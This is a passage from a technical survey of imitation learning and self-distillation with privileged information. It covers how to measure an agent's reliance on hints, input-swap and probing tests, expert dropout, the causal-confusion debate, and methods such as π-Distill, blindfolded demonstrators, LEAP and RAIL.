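GPT-4o solved 17 problems with no hint and 17 with a wrong one, but this doesn't show that it ignored the wrong hints. It failed most of the problems even without a hint, and copying a wrong answer to one of those doesn't lower its score. Testers should therefore also count how many answers match the hint. Gemini's correct answers fell from 50 to 22 out of 100 problems. Its published accuracy fell only from 68% to 63% because that figure leaves out replies in the wrong format, which became much more common.

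Whether obedience is a mistake depends on how reliable the agent should expect the hint to be. An agent whose training hints were always right has good reason to follow the next one. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this by telling two small language models how often the source of a hint was right. The questions had four possible answers. If the source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong answers, it names a given answer with probability $r$ when that answer is right and $(1-r)/3$ when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by

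$$\Delta=\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The correct shift is zero when the stated accuracy is 25%, which is chance, and negative below that. Both models still moved towards the suggested answer when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25%, and even as 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the shift, but it added 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other. The models could respond to a negative hint, since "the answer is not (X)" moved them away from X, but they failed to discount a source that the prompt described as unreliable.

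The log-odds scale also helps in comparing agents of different ability. In three small models, the average shift in log-odds was roughly constant whether the model gave the suggested answer 10% or 90% of the time without the hint. A shift of 2 raises a probability of 10% to 45%, but raises 90% only to 98.5%, so a hint with the same effect on the log-odds can add many more percentage points to a weak agent's score than to a strong agent's.

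Part of the gap between hinted and unhinted scores may also predate training. Suppose the agent in the worked example scored 70% with the right hint and 45% without it before it trained with hints. Half of the later 50-point gap was already there:

$$50=\underbrace{25}_{\text{gap before training}}+\underbrace{20}_{\text{gain with the hint}}-\underbrace{(-5)}_{\text{change without it}}$$

Guo and colleagues use the same decomposition on the log-odds scale. When they rewarded a small network for following hints, its answers to questions without hints also changed substantially, although that stage of training included no such questions. Testing the agent with and without hints, both before and after training, separates this change from the change in how much it uses the hints.

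### How much does a success owe to the hint?

Hint reliance, the log-probability ratio from Xia and colleagues introduced earlier, is computed for each attempt. Its average over correct hinted attempts, $\rho_c$, limits how far success can fall without the hint.

Let $p_h$ be the success rate with the hint and $p$ the rate without it. The probability of a particular correct attempt $\tau$ is the probability of succeeding at all, multiplied by the share of successes that take exactly that form. Call this share $s_h(\tau)$ with the hint and $s(\tau)$ without it. The hint then makes the attempt more likely by a factor of

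$$\frac{p_h}{p}\times\frac{s_h(\tau)}{s(\tau)}$$

The logarithm of this factor, averaged over the correct hinted attempts, is $\rho_c$. The first fraction contributes $\log(p_h/p)$, and the second contributes the KL divergence between correct attempts with and without the hint. A KL divergence can't be negative, so

$$\rho_c\ge\log\frac{p_h}{p},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p\ge p_h\,e^{-\rho_c}$$

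With 80% hinted success and a reliance of 3 nats, the guaranteed success rate without the hint is $0.8\times e^{-3}$, or about 4%.

The true rate could be much higher than the guaranteed minimum. If it were 50%, the difference in success would account for only 0.47 of the 3 nats, and the other 2.53 would come from solving the problems in a different way or in different words. Wording alone can raise reliance, so a low reliance is more informative than a high one. Xia and colleagues noticed that introducing the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" led their model to write "Given the hint", which it would rarely write without one.

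The bound needs the total reliance, not the per-token figure used in practice. A total of 3 nats over 1,000 tokens is 0.003 nats per token, and putting that into the bound would appear to guarantee a success rate of 79.8%. Even with the correct figure, the bound describes only the model at the time of measurement, not after it has trained on those attempts.

### Comparing offline agreement with closed-loop success

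For the tests so far, the tester has to suspect a particular hint. A tester with no particular hint in mind can compare how accurately the agent predicts held-out demonstrations with how often it succeeds when it acts for itself. A large gap means that something the agent relied on in the demonstrations no longer holds when it acts.

In *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), a small network learned to fly a drone through simulated forests from about 5.5 million frames of an expert program flying with privileged information. On held-out frames, the network's velocity commands typically differed from the expert's by 0.02 metres per second, and it chose the same type of manoeuvre in 98.0% of frames. But it completed none of its 60 missions, crashing in 52% of them and running out of time in the rest.

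Such a gap doesn't identify its cause, however. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists four reasons why offline and closed-loop results disagree in driving:

- Offline tests use situations that the expert reached, while a closed-loop test uses those that the agent reaches.
- Offline scores often penalise a valid manoeuvre because the expert chose a different one.
- Offline tests usually leave out the reactions of other road users and the consequences of breaking rules.
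- Closed-loop results depend on the vehicle's controller, the simulator and chance.

The choice of offline score matters too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for driving systems on different benchmarks. For seven systems, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human driver's path and closed-loop score, but the figures printed in the paper give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero. The score from NAVSIM, the benchmark described earlier, tracked the closed-loop score much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

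One of those eight, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, because the closed-loop benchmark penalises cars that go too slowly. So an agent can drop in rank without depending on missing information.

### Swapping one input between situations

To find out which inputs the drone's network relied on, Lee took pairs of recorded frames and replaced one input in the first frame with the same input from the second. If the network relies on that input, its command should move towards the expert's command in the second frame. The expert's commands in the two frames typically differed by 1.13 metres per second.

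| Swapped input | Change in command (m/s) | Remaining difference from the expert's command in the second frame (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous command | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Measured velocity | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Camera image | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Goal | 0.01 | Not reported |

The network mostly repeated the previous command and ignored both its destination and the forest, which is the copycat problem described earlier. Repetition fits the demonstrations very well because consecutive commands usually differed by no more than about 0.02 metres per second.

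A network trained without the previous command followed the measured velocity instead, and it also failed all 60 missions. Lee later trained a network with DAgger and withheld both inputs. Swapping the image or the goal now changed the command by more than 0.4 metres per second. But the network fitted the demonstrations less well, and it completed 13% of 180 missions, compared with 21% for the best DAgger network, which had both inputs.

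Swap results also depend on which frames are used. On the expert's frames, swapping the image changed the best DAgger network's command by only 0.02 metres per second. On frames from the network's own flights, the typical change was 0.17 metres per second, and in a tenth of the frames it was at least 1.41. The network did use the camera once it had left the expert's path, but a swap test on demonstrations alone would have missed this.

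The test also doesn't show how much of the failure is due to copying. When Lee added a safety layer that kept obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and could override the network, success rose from 21% to 52% with no change to the network's weights. All these results come from simulation, with one training run for each version of the network.

Replacing an input with a mismatched one can reveal influence that removing it leaves unclear. When *LA4VLA* (2026) removed the camera image from a robot policy's input, the arm's paths scattered and barely reflected the instruction. That might mean only that the missing image disrupted the policy. When the policy instead received an image from the same scene that didn't match the instruction, the arm could move against the instruction, which shows that the image influenced its direction.

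*When Vision Overrides Language* changes the instruction instead. Robots often carried out the task they had practised in a scene, even when they were given an instruction for a different task. When the researchers removed the objects used in the practised task, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The robots had been treating those objects as a cue for the practised task. As with any swap, a tester has to make sure that the new combination of inputs could occur in practice, because otherwise the agent may just be reacting to an impossible situation.

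### Hiding the expert midway

If the extra information comes from an expert that the agent can watch, testers can hide the expert partway through a task. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) calls this expert dropout and uses it for testing and training. Its agent earns points for visiting coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in a particular order, which a scripted expert knows but the agent doesn't. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

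The test runs the agent with the expert visible throughout, hidden throughout, and visible only for the first half. If the agent's scores are $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{solo}}$ and $A_{\text{half}}$, and the expert scores $E$, the transmission score is

$$CT=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing matches the expert's score in the first condition, scores zero alone, and gets half the expert's score in the last condition. Its transmission score is therefore 0.75. An agent that continues correctly after the expert leaves has a transmission score of 1. A transmission score of zero means that watching the expert made no difference, either because the agent can manage alone or because it fails in every condition. In one training run, the transmission score rose to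 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back towards zero as the agent learned to discover the order by experiment.

A score of 0.75 is ambiguous too. An agent that remembers what it saw also scores 0.75 if it gets three quarters of the expert's points whether the expert stays or leaves, and none when it is alone. Testers need to look at the scores for these three conditions separately.

Expert dropout makes the expert appear and disappear at random during training, so the agent earns more reward if it remembers the demonstration. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, compared ten training runs with dropout and ten with the expert always present. Agents trained with dropout reached higher transmission scores but learned more slowly. In a separate test, an agent trained with dropout kept visiting the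 spheres correctly long after the expert had gone, while an agent trained without it did not. The successful agent had also trained on gradually harder tasks, so dropout may not explain the whole difference.

With dropout, the agent learned to remember demonstrations but not to check them. When the expert showed a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that order, even though it lost a point for each wrong sphere.

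*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) reports values of about zero on the same measure. Its agents play a survival game based on Minecraft, with experts that become invisible 50 steps into each episode. Transmission was −0.056 ± 0.083 with standard training and −0.010 ± 0.080 with an extra training objective meant to encourage learning from others.

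This test had little room for a positive result. Agents that never saw the experts averaged 15.44 achievements per episode, and the experts averaged 15.84. An agent that matched the experts in both of the other conditions would have scored only $(15.84-15.44)/15.84$, or about 0.025. The result therefore can't show whether these agents can learn from an expert who knows much more than they do. The invisible experts also stayed in the game and left tools behind, so the "solo" agents had some help.

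### Probing the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activations. The tester runs the trained agent in many situations, records its activations, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Accuracy above chance means that the activations contain the fact in a form the probe can detect, but the agent may not use it.

Grant and colleagues found that probes could easily read the instruction from robot models' activations, even where the instruction had little effect on behaviour. Similarly, the driving model described earlier detected a stationary obstacle but often didn't use that information to brake.

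A failed probe is also limited evidence, because a more complex probe might succeed. The failure is more convincing when the same kind of probe can recover other information. For example, Mammadov and colleagues could predict an agent's position perfectly but its privileged target no better than chance.

If the demonstrator's information never entered the learner's input, a successful probe means the learner inferred it from its observations or memorised it for particular training cases. Testing the probe on new cases helps distinguish these two explanations. The recordings should also include the agent's own attempts, because the robot that reported its button presses accurately on demonstrations lost most of that accuracy when it acted on its own.

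To show that an agent uses the information a probe finds, testers have to change the activations and watch the agent's behaviour. Grant and colleagues recorded a robot model's activations during one task and inserted them while the model faced a different scene and instruction. With π0.5, the simulated arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rates for two other models were 52.1% and 57.0%.

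The test was also repeated on a physical arm, after the original object had been moved 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old location and either closed on empty air or picked up another block that happened to be there. The inserted activations therefore specified a location rather than an object. However, replacing so much of a network's activity at once doesn't show which part matters, and a network may behave differently when its activations come from the scene in front of it.

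## How do we know that the extra information caused a failure?

An agent can rely on extra information and still fail for some other reason. The drone network described earlier mostly repeated its own last command, but a network trained without the last command as an input also failed every mission. Testers have to consider other causes before they blame the extra information.

### Failures that need no hint

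Small errors can build up in any imitation-trained agent, even one that never had a hint. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on one step in a thousand while it stays on the demonstrator's path, and the task takes 100 steps. If every mistake stayed isolated, the learner would average 0.1 mistakes per run. But one mistake can take it somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it may then get every later step wrong. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard bounds. With error rate $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is about $T\varepsilon$ if mistakes stay isolated and can approach $T^2\varepsilon$ if they lead to more mistakes, which here allows an average of up to 10 per run.

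Small changes in prompt format can also affect the student's performance. Training code often pads short prompts with blank tokens so that all prompts in a batch have the same length. The model ignores the blanks, but they shift the position where its answer starts. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by self-distillation with the blanks either after or before the prompt. On AIME 2025, the student trained with blanks after the prompt scored 2.0 points above the original model, and the student trained with blanks before the prompt scored 1.7 points below it, although their teachers saw the same solutions. Each figure comes from one training run, so part of the difference may be chance.

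A shortage of training data can be mistaken for dependence on the extra information, because a few examples do little to teach a network to use the right input rather than a misleading one. If the performance gap between agents trained with and without the extra information closes as demonstrations are added, the shortage was at least part of the cause.

Forgetting is another possible cause of failure, since training on a new task can erase older skills. Studies conflict on how self-distillation affects forgetting. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, one group found that it reduced forgetting compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A second found that it caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning when a model learned several tasks in sequence, and a third found that it caused less. Forgetting should also lower scores on tasks that have nothing to do with the hint.

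Finally, the training method may cause the failure by itself. In one of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had no solution and ran in the same mode as the student. Training should have changed the student very little, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. When the teacher's prompt contained irrelevant worked physics problems, the student scored 18.7%. The student did far worse without the physics solutions than with them, so the physics result alone would not show that those solutions caused the harm.

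The researchers don't explain the collapse. One possible cause is the cap on how much each possible token can add to the loss, which was 50,000 times lower than in their runs with a smaller model. Hossain and colleagues showed that such a cap can reverse the direction in which training pushes a token. But the same cap did no such harm when the teacher had a mathematics solution.

### The dispute over causal confusion

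de Haan and colleagues blame a misidentified cause for failures like braking by the dashboard light. Spencer and colleagues disagree. They point out that in the causal graph behind that diagnosis, the learner observes everything that the expert acts on, so for a complete observation $s$,

$$P(a\mid do(s))=P(a\mid s)$$

With unlimited demonstrations covering every combination of inputs, behaviour cloning would find the right policy without any causal analysis. Spencer and colleagues argue that real learners fail because their data are limited or their networks can't represent the expert's policy. Such a learner comes to rely on an input that predicts the expert's actions well but that the learner's own actions will change. Its first mistake alters that input, which leads to the next mistake.

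The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. For the brake light alone, observing and intervening give different results, as the earlier example showed. For the light and the road together, the equation above would settle the matter if the demonstrations covered every combination, but no frame shows the light on while the expert isn't braking.

In de Haan and colleagues' benchmarks, the extra input was the previous action. Experts sometimes change what they are doing, so the recordings contain some informative moments, but not many. According to Spencer and colleagues' account, enough data and a well-trained network should remove most of the problem here. They cloned experts from 25 demonstrations per task, with and without the previous action.

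| Average reward | Expert | Clone | Clone that sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

Adding the previous action as an input made little difference on MountainCar, HalfCheetah and three other tasks. On the walking robots Ant and Walker2d, it lowered the average reward by 13% and 17%, but rewards varied so much that these drops could be chance. Seeing the previous action therefore need not ruin a clone, but these results don't overturn the earlier findings, since MountainCar is the only task that both groups tested with this input.

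Removing the input doesn't settle the dispute either. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then ran it with different subsets and used the total reward to choose among them. On MountainCar and Hopper, they found the subset that contained the true causes and left out the previous action within a few dozen episodes. Reward rose nearly to that of a network trained without the previous action. The demonstrations and the network's weights stayed the same, so the input caused most of the lost reward. But both accounts predict this recovery, because leaving out the input also breaks the loop in which one mistake leads to the next.

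A better test would compare two repairs that leave the input in place. Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to existing demonstrations of those situations. If the learner is in some situation ten times as often as the expert was, each demonstration of it counts ten times. The second repair, used in DAgger, is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

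| What is wrong with the recordings | Reweighting old demonstrations | Asking the expert again |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's situations are rare in them | Helps | Helps |
| They never separate the misleading input from the right action | Doesn't help | Helps |
| The expert knew something that they leave out | Doesn't help | Helps |

The fork-in-the-road example described earlier belongs in the last row. The expert repeats its first move even when a false signal contradicts it, so giving those demonstrations more weight would still teach the learner to repeat its own first guess. Asking the expert what to do in the learner's own episodes would correct this.

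Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning fails even with unlimited data if the recordings leave out something the expert knew. Vuorio and colleagues' bandit network failed this way despite unlimited fresh demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues could not show much benefit from reweighting on the standard benchmarks, because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the expert. For somebody investigating a particular failure, the dispute matters mainly for choosing a repair, since the extra input can be the cause under either account.

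### What a student learns without a solution

In self-distillation, the comparable question is how much of a student's change comes from the teacher's extra information. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They prepared six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 mathematics problems, ranging from the bare answer to a complete record of a model's reasoning. All six ended in the same answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each version in the teacher's prompt. In two further conditions, the teacher saw either no reference or another problem's answer. Before this training, the model scored 80.2% on 384 test problems.

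| What the teacher saw | Training runs | Gain after 100 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 3 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 3 | 1.67 |
| Right answer only | 4 | 2.41 |
| Central method | 1 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 1 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 3 | 3.10 |
| Narrative summary | 1 | 2.54 |
| Complete reasoning | 4 | 2.38 |

Much of the gain did not depend on the reference solution. The teacher had its longer thinking mode on while the student wrote short, direct answers, so the two differed even when neither was given a solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference helped the student use abilities it already had.

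The polished solution added 1.30 points to the gain without a reference, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41. But the researchers compared six versions with that control, and six independent tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests. In the formal comparison, which used one run of each version, the correction raised the p-value for the polished solution from 0.024 to about 0.15, which is too high to establish a benefit, though there may be one.

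Accuracy fell instead of rising when the student trained on long responses in thinking mode. These responses could exceed 20,000 tokens, while the direct answers had at most 1,024. Training still scored only the first 1,024 tokens. The table shows accuracy after 50 steps.

| What the teacher saw | Student trained on short answers | Student trained on long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 83.6% | 75.2% |
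| Polished solution | 84.6% | 77.5% |
| Complete reasoning | 82.4% | 75.1% |

SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, showed the same reversal with the complete reasoning. It scored 82.2% before training, 84.8% after training on short answers, and 78.0% after training on long ones.

We can't tell from these runs whether the long responses or the references caused the losses. The student's mode, the length of its responses and the share that training scored all changed together, and none of the long-response runs left out the reference. When the student is also in thinking mode, the reference is the main remaining difference between it and its teacher, so nearly everything the student learns at first comes from the reference. A harmful reference could explain the losses if the benefit of the thinking teacher had hidden that harm in the short-answer runs.

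The SmolLM3 results also show that a student can get worse for reasons other than the reference its teacher saw. After 100 steps on short answers, the student whose teacher saw no reference scored 5.3 points below the untrained model. The student whose teacher saw the complete reasoning scored only 2.2 points below it, so the reference reduced the damage. Comparing this second student only with the untrained model would wrongly suggest that the reference caused the loss.

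### Another problem's solution

Giving the teacher the solution to another problem keeps its prompt long and mathematical but removes the extra information about the current question. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 before training, 45.0% after training with the right solutions and 55.8% after training with solutions to other problems. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports a similar result for the same model. The model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the right solutions and to 67.6% with mismatched ones.

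Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-1.7B, where replacing the polished solution or the key steps with those from another problem lowered scores by about two points. Their teacher was in thinking mode, while the teachers in the other two comparisons were not. All of these results come from single training runs. They show that a student's improvement after such training doesn't prove it learned from the solution, though they don't show that the right solution is useless.

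The same control can expose misleading measurements of the learning process. *Rethinking Privileged Information* compared the change in a student's token probabilities with the changes caused by adding the reference and by turning on thinking mode. A combination of the two could account for 88% to 97% of the student's change. When the calculation used teacher prompts about other problems, the figure was 94% to 98%, so a high figure does not show that the student learned from its teacher's view of the problem.

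### What a fair comparison needs

To show that hints in demonstrations did harm, researchers need a comparison set made without hints but with the same demonstrator, tasks, number of examples and rules for discarding failures. Matching the tasks needs particular care because hints let a demonstrator solve harder problems, so keeping only its successes can leave the hinted set with harder tasks. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using the same 935 problems for both sets.

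Replacing the hint with an empty or random one tests whether its content matters or just its presence. Either control can have its own effect, because an empty hint may be unfamiliar to the agent and a random hint, such as another problem's solution, may teach a useful style. Using both makes it easier to tell which part of a change comes from the information itself.

The comparison should also give both methods equal computing time. On Qwen3-8B, each step took 20.6 seconds for self-distillation and 11.2 seconds for a common form of reinforcement learning, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers*. Stopping both after the same number of steps would give self-distillation almost twice as much time.

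Comparisons between two versions of the same method also depend on when each run stops. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, scoring more of each long response seemed to raise accuracy by about four points. But they had stopped those runs at step 25 and the standard run at step 50. With every run stopped at step 25, the difference was less than one point.

Repeated training runs show how much of a difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues trained four times with the complete reasoning, changing only the random seed, and the gains were 2.4, 3.1, 2.8 and 1.2 points. That 1.9-point spread is larger than the polished solution's advantage. Sampling many answers from one trained model, as Ichihara and colleagues did, doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

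Testing a second model family helps show whether a result is specific to the first. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models. It also recommends comparing results on older and recent benchmarks, because some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.

### Ranking the evidence

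The table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest by how directly it can show that extra information caused a failure. A single noisy run near the bottom may still be less convincing than a careful study further up.

| Evidence | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestive transcript | Whether the habit did any harm | The appeal to an absent "reference solution" |
| Two measures that change together | Whether one caused the other | Leakage rising while accuracy fell in Yang and colleagues' runs |
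| A changed input to a trained agent | Whether training with the information made the agent worse | The drone swap test |
| Matched training with and without the information | Which feature of the demonstrations did the harm | Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning comparison |
| The same, with null hints, several seeds and a second model family | Whether the effect holds in other tasks and training set-ups | Part of Zhang and colleagues' study |
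| A controlled change that makes the failure appear and disappear | How common the failure is elsewhere | de Haan and colleagues' previous-action experiments |

De Haan and colleagues' benchmark results belong at the bottom of the table, with the strongest evidence, because adding the previous action produced the failure and leaving it out again removed most of the failure. Their evidence from realistic driving is weaker because the policy with history received much more than its last action.

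The clearest case of privileged information causing a failure is the Corners task from Mammadov and colleagues, where giving the cloned policy its target removed the failure completely. The task is much simpler than driving or mathematics, though.

Among studies of language models, Lee and colleagues come closest to showing a reversible failure. The student did worse when the demonstrator was shown the answer, and deleting the line where the answer first appeared recovered most of the loss in the worst-affected group. Kaur and colleagues varied how much the teacher saw. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that full solutions lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms, while the final answer alone changed the student's performance little. The training method was the same in both cases, so the method alone can't explain the loss.

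Yang and colleagues claim that leaked solutions lower accuracy, but their evidence is only that two measures changed together. A stronger test would be to train the same model twice with the same informed teacher, and in one run prevent the student from learning to refer to a solution. If accuracy fell equally in both runs, those references would not be the cause.

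## When does training with extra information work, and how is dependence prevented?

Training with extra information works when the learner can recover what it needs from its own observations, or can act well without it. A customer-service agent whose demonstrator had an order number in a hint can ask the customer for the number. An agent in the four-door room can't find out which risky door is good, but it can open the safe one. In both cases the learner needs a behaviour that a fully informed demonstrator never shows, because a demonstrator that has the number doesn't ask for it and one that knows the good door doesn't open the safe one. Methods for preventing dependence differ mainly in where the learner gets this behaviour.

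### Learning with and without the hint

In π-Distill, the method of Penaloza and colleagues, it comes from reward. They turned successful runs by DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, into hints, and trained one network in two roles, with the hint and without it. The hinted role maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $\pi_T$ is the policy with the hint, $\pi_S$ is the policy without it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The unhinted role learns from the hinted role's attempts, in proportion to the reward they earned.

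The penalty discourages shortcuts that only the hint makes possible. Suppose the hinted role types an order number immediately with probability 0.9, while the unhinted role would do so with probability 0.001. Taking that step adds $\ln 900$, or about 6.8, to the penalty before multiplication by $\beta$. If instead the hinted role looks the number up first with probability 0.6, and the unhinted role would do so with probability 0.5, the lookup adds only 0.18.

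The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, tested without hints, on τ-Bench's retail tasks and on TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning with tools.

| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| π-Distill, updating only the unhinted role | 40.7% | 31.1% |
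| π-Distill, updating both roles | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, updating only the hinted role | 44.1% | 29.7% |

The best TravelPlanner score came from updating only the hinted role. The unhinted role shares its weights, so it improved too, and it scored close to DeepSeek V3.1's 45.0%. The lead over imitation is large on TravelPlanner but at most about two points on τ-Bench, which could be chance.

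An agent can recover much of the information in these hints on its own. On τ-Bench, for example, it can look up a customer's ID from an email address, then use the ID to find the customer's orders. The hints mostly add a good order in which to do things.

Penaloza and colleagues also measured how much each kind of hint changed the model's behaviour before training. A larger initial difference between the hinted and unhinted policies generally went with a worse final result. A very small difference could also cause trouble. When the hints on τ-Bench contained only tool names and only the hinted role was updated, the two policies became almost identical early in training because the hinted role had learned to ignore the hint. The result was worse than reinforcement learning without hints.

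The pattern did not hold for their on-policy variant, in which the unhinted role makes the attempts. The most detailed hints often worked best in that variant, although on τ-Bench they gave Qwen3-8B its worst result. These comparisons are observational, because the kinds of hint differed both in content and in how much they changed behaviour. Rewording one hint in several ways would vary how much it changes behaviour while keeping its content nearly constant.

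### Restricting the demonstrator

A more direct approach is to make the demonstrator behave as if it knew less. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, hid part of the scene from human demonstrators but recorded the whole scene for the learner. The demonstrators used images from a robot arm's cameras to steer it and insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes. Software masked the hole in the images, so they had to find the right angle by trial and error.

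In one comparison, the robot learned from a square and a star, then attempted a plus and an ellipse as well. Some demonstrators saw random noise over the whole image instead of a mask.

| Demonstrator's view | Successful demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
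| Strong noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

A demonstrator with a clear view turns the peg straight to the right angle. The learner can fit those demonstrations by linking each familiar shape to its angle, which doesn't help with a new shape. A blindfolded demonstrator has to search, and the same search works for other shapes. The learner could always see the hole, so this experiment is about overfitting to familiar tasks, not an imitation gap. But restricting the demonstrator in this way would also prevent a gap if it hid everything the learner can't observe. Nguyen and colleagues did this for driving when they rewrote the expert to ignore road users outside the learner's view.

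Blindfolded demonstrations are longer, so the learner also gets more data. An experiment tested whether this explained the benefit, using a maze game in which blindfolded players saw only their immediate surroundings. A second learner trained on enough demonstrations from sighted players to match the total number of steps in the blindfolded demonstrations. This second learner still did well on the training mazes and poorly on new ones.

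Zisselman and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's shortfall on new tasks. One of its terms is proportional to

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where $I$ is the information about the particular task that reaches the demonstrator's decisions, and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting $I$ to a quarter therefore lowers this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another term grows when the blindfold makes the demonstrator choose worse actions, as very strong noise did. Each kind of task may need its own blindfold, and the learner needs a memory to reproduce a search.

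Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, let the teacher see hidden information but restricted what it could reveal. Their method, LEAP, trained Llama3-8B, a small language model, to do household tasks in a text game. When the student failed, the teacher, GPT-4o, corrected its actions and the reasons it gave for them. GPT-4o could see where every object was but was instructed to give general reasons. If a phone was in desk 1, for example, it would advise searching the desks before the drawers because phones are often on desks.

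One round of these corrections raised the student's success on 134 unfamiliar games from 65.7% to 91.0%. GPT-4o without the hidden information also scored 65.7%. Llama3-8B reached 91.8% after two rounds of corrections from a copy of itself that had the hidden information, so in this game the teacher's access to that information mattered more than its capability.

Choudhury and Sodhi then varied the teacher's prompt in five steps, from allowing almost no use of the hidden information to allowing free use. Students reached 73.1% with the most restricted teacher and 91% with the middle one, but 5.22% with the least restricted, far below the 65.7% the student scored before any correction. The least restricted teacher often chose the right action but gave the object's hidden location as the reason.

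The middle setting works because objects in the game have usual places. Averaged over thousands of games, the teacher's choices show where phones tend to be, which helps the student in a house it has never seen. Averaging doesn't help in the four-door room, because each risky door is equally likely to be good. The weakness of the middle setting is that only a prompt restrains the teacher, which may choose the desk because the phone is there and add the general reason afterwards. If the phone were in the bathtub, the teacher could give an equally fluent reason for searching bathtubs, and that would mislead the student.

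In RAIL (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning), Mammadov and colleagues use the teacher's network to limit what information the teacher can act on. One encoder turns the teacher's observation into a short numerical code, and another does the same for the learner's observation. Training makes the two codes similar when they describe the same moment and different when they describe different moments. Information only the teacher can see doesn't help match the codes, so training tends to drop it. The teacher then learns from reward, with its code as the only input. At test time, the teacher's policy runs on the learner's code.

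In the Corners task, where only the teacher observes the target, the probe correctly predicted the target from the teacher's code 25.4% of the time, against 25% by chance. The teacher therefore had to learn to search the corners, and the learner could do the same. Both succeeded in every trial.

This depends on training the encoders without reward. When reward also trained them, the learner's success in Corners fell from 100% to 28%, because the hidden target helps the teacher earn reward and training put information about the target back into the code. In TunnelVision, success fell from 100% to 18%.

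Reinforcement learning from the learner's own view also solves both of these tasks, so they don't show that a teacher is worth having. CollectHealth, which the learner sees through a camera, is better evidence because RAIL reached 98% on it, compared with 78% for reinforcement learning. However, RAIL requires paired observations of the same moments, and Mammadov and colleagues don't guarantee that the code leaves out everything the learner can't recover.

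### When the corrector knows too much

On-policy correction fixes the fork in the road described earlier, because the signals there gradually reveal the right direction and the expert's answers reflect this. It fails when the learner's observations don't reveal enough. At the centre of the Corners grid, the informed teacher recommends each of the four corners in a quarter of episodes. After one step towards the north-east corner, its advice is still split four ways, because that step has revealed nothing. A learner that copies the average keeps changing direction. It would do much better to check the corners one by one, but the teacher never recommends this.

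DAgger failed in most trials of both Corners and TunnelVision, where the teacher never needs to turn and look. It did much better in CollectHealth, perhaps because moving through the room soon brings the boxes into view.

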